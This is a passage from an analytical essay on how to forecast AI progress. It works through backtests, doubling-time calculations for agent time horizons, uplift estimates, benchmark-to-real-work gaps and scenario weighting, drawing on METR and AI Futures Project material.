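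Uplift was still far behind the other measures in August. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons don't measure exactly the same thing, but this is a very large change for three months. Anyone who had pushed dates back in August because of the uplift score would have had to reverse the correction by November.

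### A forecast started in September 2024

Few AI forecasts are old enough to grade, so researchers also use backtests, in which they apply a forecasting method to a past period using only earlier data. Ho and colleagues tried this with capability scores they had estimated from 38 benchmarks. They drew a straight line through the scores of the best models up to September 2024 and extended it for a year. The line slightly underestimated the scores that followed.

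The cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which set every new record after October 2024. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose the worst possible starting date, so the backtest shows how well the method performs when a new technology arrives rather than how large its error usually is.

An error that looks small in one unit can be large in another. Ho and colleagues searched for the largest bend in the trend and found it in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A forecaster who had kept to the slower rate would have been 0.34 units too low after one year. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, the forecast time horizon would then have been too short by a factor of 3.5, and after three years by a factor of about 40.

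A strict backtest would also estimate the scores using only results available at the start of the forecast period. Later results change the estimates of how hard the early benchmarks were, so a score calculated in 2025 contains information that a forecaster in 2024 didn't have.

One starting date is too few to estimate a typical error. A better test would start a new one-year forecast every month and collect all the errors. AI forecasters have an advantage over climate scientists because AI capability changes enough in a year to make even a short forecast a useful test. But the same unexpected events affect forecasts that cover overlapping months, so three years of monthly forecasts amount to only about three independent tests.

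Ho and colleagues also tested whether their method could detect an acceleration, using artificial benchmark scores with a known pace, much as climate researchers treat a model as the real world. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But when the pace had not changed, it still wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

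An alarm from such a method should therefore raise a forecaster's probability of an acceleration only moderately. If the method catches 95% of real accelerations and the forecaster initially thinks an acceleration is as likely as not, an alarm raises the probability to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.38), or 71%, where 0.38 is the false alarm rate. The method found a speed-up of 1.95 times in the real data, just below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set for an alarm.

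### From 16 minutes to a month of work

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI agents will have an 80% time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. If the horizon is now $h$ and doubles every $d$ months, it reaches the target $H$ after

$$t = d \log_2 \frac{H}{h}$$

Naam provides two possible starting points. He estimates a horizon of 16 minutes for real research tasks at OpenAI, while OpenAI's benchmark scores would imply one 33 times as long, or 8.8 hours.

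| Starting point | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 9.3 | 37 months | 74 months |
| 8.8 hours | 4.2 | 17 months | 34 months |

Counted from October 2026, these times end in November 2029, December 2032, March 2028 and August 2029.

A constant gap delays the date by a fixed amount. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so the delay is 20 months at the faster rate and 40 at the slower one. A forecaster can accept Naam's figure and still expect agents to do month-long tasks before 2030, if the gap stays the same and the horizon keeps doubling every four months.

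The gap may also be much smaller. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies are only a half or a third of those on METR's tasks, and adds that this gap doesn't seem to be growing quickly. That would mean a delay of four to six months. The estimate is the writer's judgement and doesn't come with data as detailed as OpenAI's, and the post's figures are for 50% success. The same post estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. AI would reach a horizon of one working month on those tasks about 17 months earlier than on METR's.

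If the gap widens, it changes the rate as well. Let the benchmark horizon double every $d_b$ months and the gap every $d_g$ months. The doubling time $d_r$ of the real horizon then follows from

$$\frac{1}{d_r} = \frac{1}{d_b} - \frac{1}{d_g}$$

If the benchmark horizon doubles every four months and the gap doubles every eight, the real horizon doubles every eight months and reaches one working month in 74 months. If the gap also doubled every four months, agents would make no progress on real tasks.

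If the gap kept widening at that rate for all 74 months, agents would by then complete benchmark tasks that take a person about 1,700 years, but would only just manage a month of ordinary work. That is hard to believe, and long before then either the gap would stop widening or the benchmark trend would slow.

There are also too few data on real tasks to settle how fast horizons are growing. The rough horizons calculated earlier from OpenAI's success rates, 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, imply a doubling time of about 19 months. At that rate, the horizon would take more than 14 years to reach a working month. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the same calculation would give a little over four years to reach it.

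### A procedure for AI forecasts

A forecaster has to define what is being forecast before choosing any data. "AI can do a month of work" leaves open whose month it is, what kind of work, how often the agent has to succeed, who judges the result, whether unreleased models count, and whether the forecast allows for a deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project admitted in August that it had been unclear about slowdowns. Its documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for them, while some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. The project now assumes that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

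The forecaster should next choose a measure as close to the target as possible. For a forecast about delegated research, the success rate on delegated research is closer than a benchmark index. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can agree about future benchmark scores and still expect very different dates, because some of them doubt that the scores mean much. A forecaster who uses an index should say how far it is from the target.

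The closest measure can also be the worst measured. An example is uplift, the AI Futures Project's preferred measure for predicting the automated coder. In August, Kokotajlo's best guesses were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months. The next table changes only the present uplift:

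| Present uplift | Basis | Time to an automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound, from a METR study | 44 months |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's best guess | 21 months |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff in April 2026 | 13 months |

These dates are two and a half years apart, although they all use the same growth rate and the same target.

Next, the forecaster has to add structural error. Costa treats a benchmark score as the joint result of the AI model, the test version, how the agent runs, its computing budget, the scorer and the date, so the score can change when the model doesn't. The estimated trend also depends on which models are included. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, but according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the figure is 1.4 when METR includes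 models from all developers. METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

More scores of the same kind would not show which reason is right, so a forecaster should use METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Suppose a milestone is 24 months away at the old pace. It would be about 18 months away at 1.3 times that pace, 13 months at 1.9 times, and 8 months at 3 times.

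The link between benchmark and real work needs its own estimate, with one number for the present gap and another for how quickly it changes. A company could measure both by running each new model on a benchmark and on a fixed sample of real tasks. Until one does, forecasters can only calculate the date under several assumptions and give each a weight. The weights and chances in this example are invented:

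| Gap between benchmark and real work | Time to a working month | Weight | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3, constant | 23 months | 40% | 95% |
| Factor of 33, constant | 37 months | 40% | 45% |
| Factor of 33, doubling every 8 months | 74 months | 20% | almost none |

The overall chance within three years is 0.4 × 95% + 0.4 × 45%, or 56%. The weighted average of the three times is 39 months, a poor summary because it hides the one-in-five chance of a wait of about six years.

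Rival growth curves should also be weighted by how well each predicted later data. The S-curve that best fitted METR's old results made the worst forecast. Curves based on the same data or chosen by the same person should share a weight. Kokotajlo chose the inputs for his estimates from time horizons, revenue and uplift, and they all went into one model. Even so, in August he was struck that the three had "independently" given him basically the same date for the automated coder. The group says its members tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admits they may still have been biased towards their existing beliefs.

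A new measurement should change the weights on a model's simulated futures gradually. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched a speed-up of 1.7 times in November, they treated an uncertain estimate as exact. They could instead give most weight to the futures near 1.7 and some to those near 1.3 or 2, which would keep more of their model's original range.

The last step is to report the sign, the rate and the date separately, as the IPCC does for the Atlantic circulation. For the working month, the sign is positive, meaning that agents will complete longer real tasks next year than they do now. The rate is a doubling of task length every four to eight months, and the date is between September 2028 and December 2032. A reader who thinks the gap is 3 rather than 33 can then change the date without changing the rate.

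Even specialists confuse claims about when AI research will be fully automated with claims about how fast AI will progress afterward. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two such conclusions that people drew from METR's findings at Anthropic. He considers the evidence strong that full automation will come sooner, but he changed his mind only moderately about whether progress will keep accelerating after that. Continued acceleration depends on how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next one, which the date of full automation doesn't determine.

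Forecast dates also change far more with new evidence than the other two claims do. After METR's report, Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. That shift didn't require anyone to change their mind about whether AI was improving.

### Where the climate methods fail

Climate scientists can show what greenhouse gases do by running a model with and without them, but nobody can rerun Anthropic's past year without AI assistance. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is therefore a judgement. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, read the evidence differently. They tentatively attribute much of the acceleration to a faster inflow of money and other resources, but don't settle how large AI's share was.

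The AI Futures Project's model includes a hypothetical history in which research proceeds without AI assistance. For simplicity, the group used to assume that real progress had kept the same pace as in this history. As AI began to speed up research noticeably, that assumption made the predicted dates too early, and the group dropped it in August. A company could compare progress with and without AI assistance more directly by giving some research teams new agents a few months later than others. However, the teams still waiting for the agents would benefit from ideas and code that the other teams had produced with them.

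Methods that rely on a long, continuous record also work badly for AI, because tests become less informative as models improve. A thermometer that works at 15°C still works at 17°C, but a benchmark on which the best models score 98% can hardly show whether the next model is slightly better or twice as capable. Researchers then replace the benchmark and have to connect the old scale to the new one, which introduces error. A longer record normally makes a trend more certain, but a longer AI record also accumulates these errors. If each replacement leaves the scale uncertain by an independent 10%, four replacements leave it uncertain by 20%.

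Costa recommends planning for this by choosing a panel of AI systems that covers the whole range of old scores and testing each system on both versions. The panel would need to include models from several companies, and developers would have to keep their old models available.

Forecasts can also change what they describe. Climate projections influence emissions policy, but researchers put those policy decisions into the scenarios, and the ocean responds to a given amount of carbon dioxide in the same way whatever anyone has predicted. AI developers can read forecasts about their own work and change course within weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down on 12 September 2026, according to ETV Bharat, while METR was still studying his company. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee at the end of that month, as the AI Futures Project announced.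 Forecasts may also speed up AI development if a company reads of a rival's progress and decides to spend more.

Forecasters could still score their predictions after a pause if they also predicted how much AI improves with each increase in computing power. A limit on computing power would then delay the predicted dates without invalidating the test. The AI Futures Project's model already uses effective compute, and the group now explicitly simulates the training of the leading model, partly to estimate the effects of such limits. But public figures for both computing power and time horizons are rare, as Costa found, so for now only the companies themselves could score most of these predictions.
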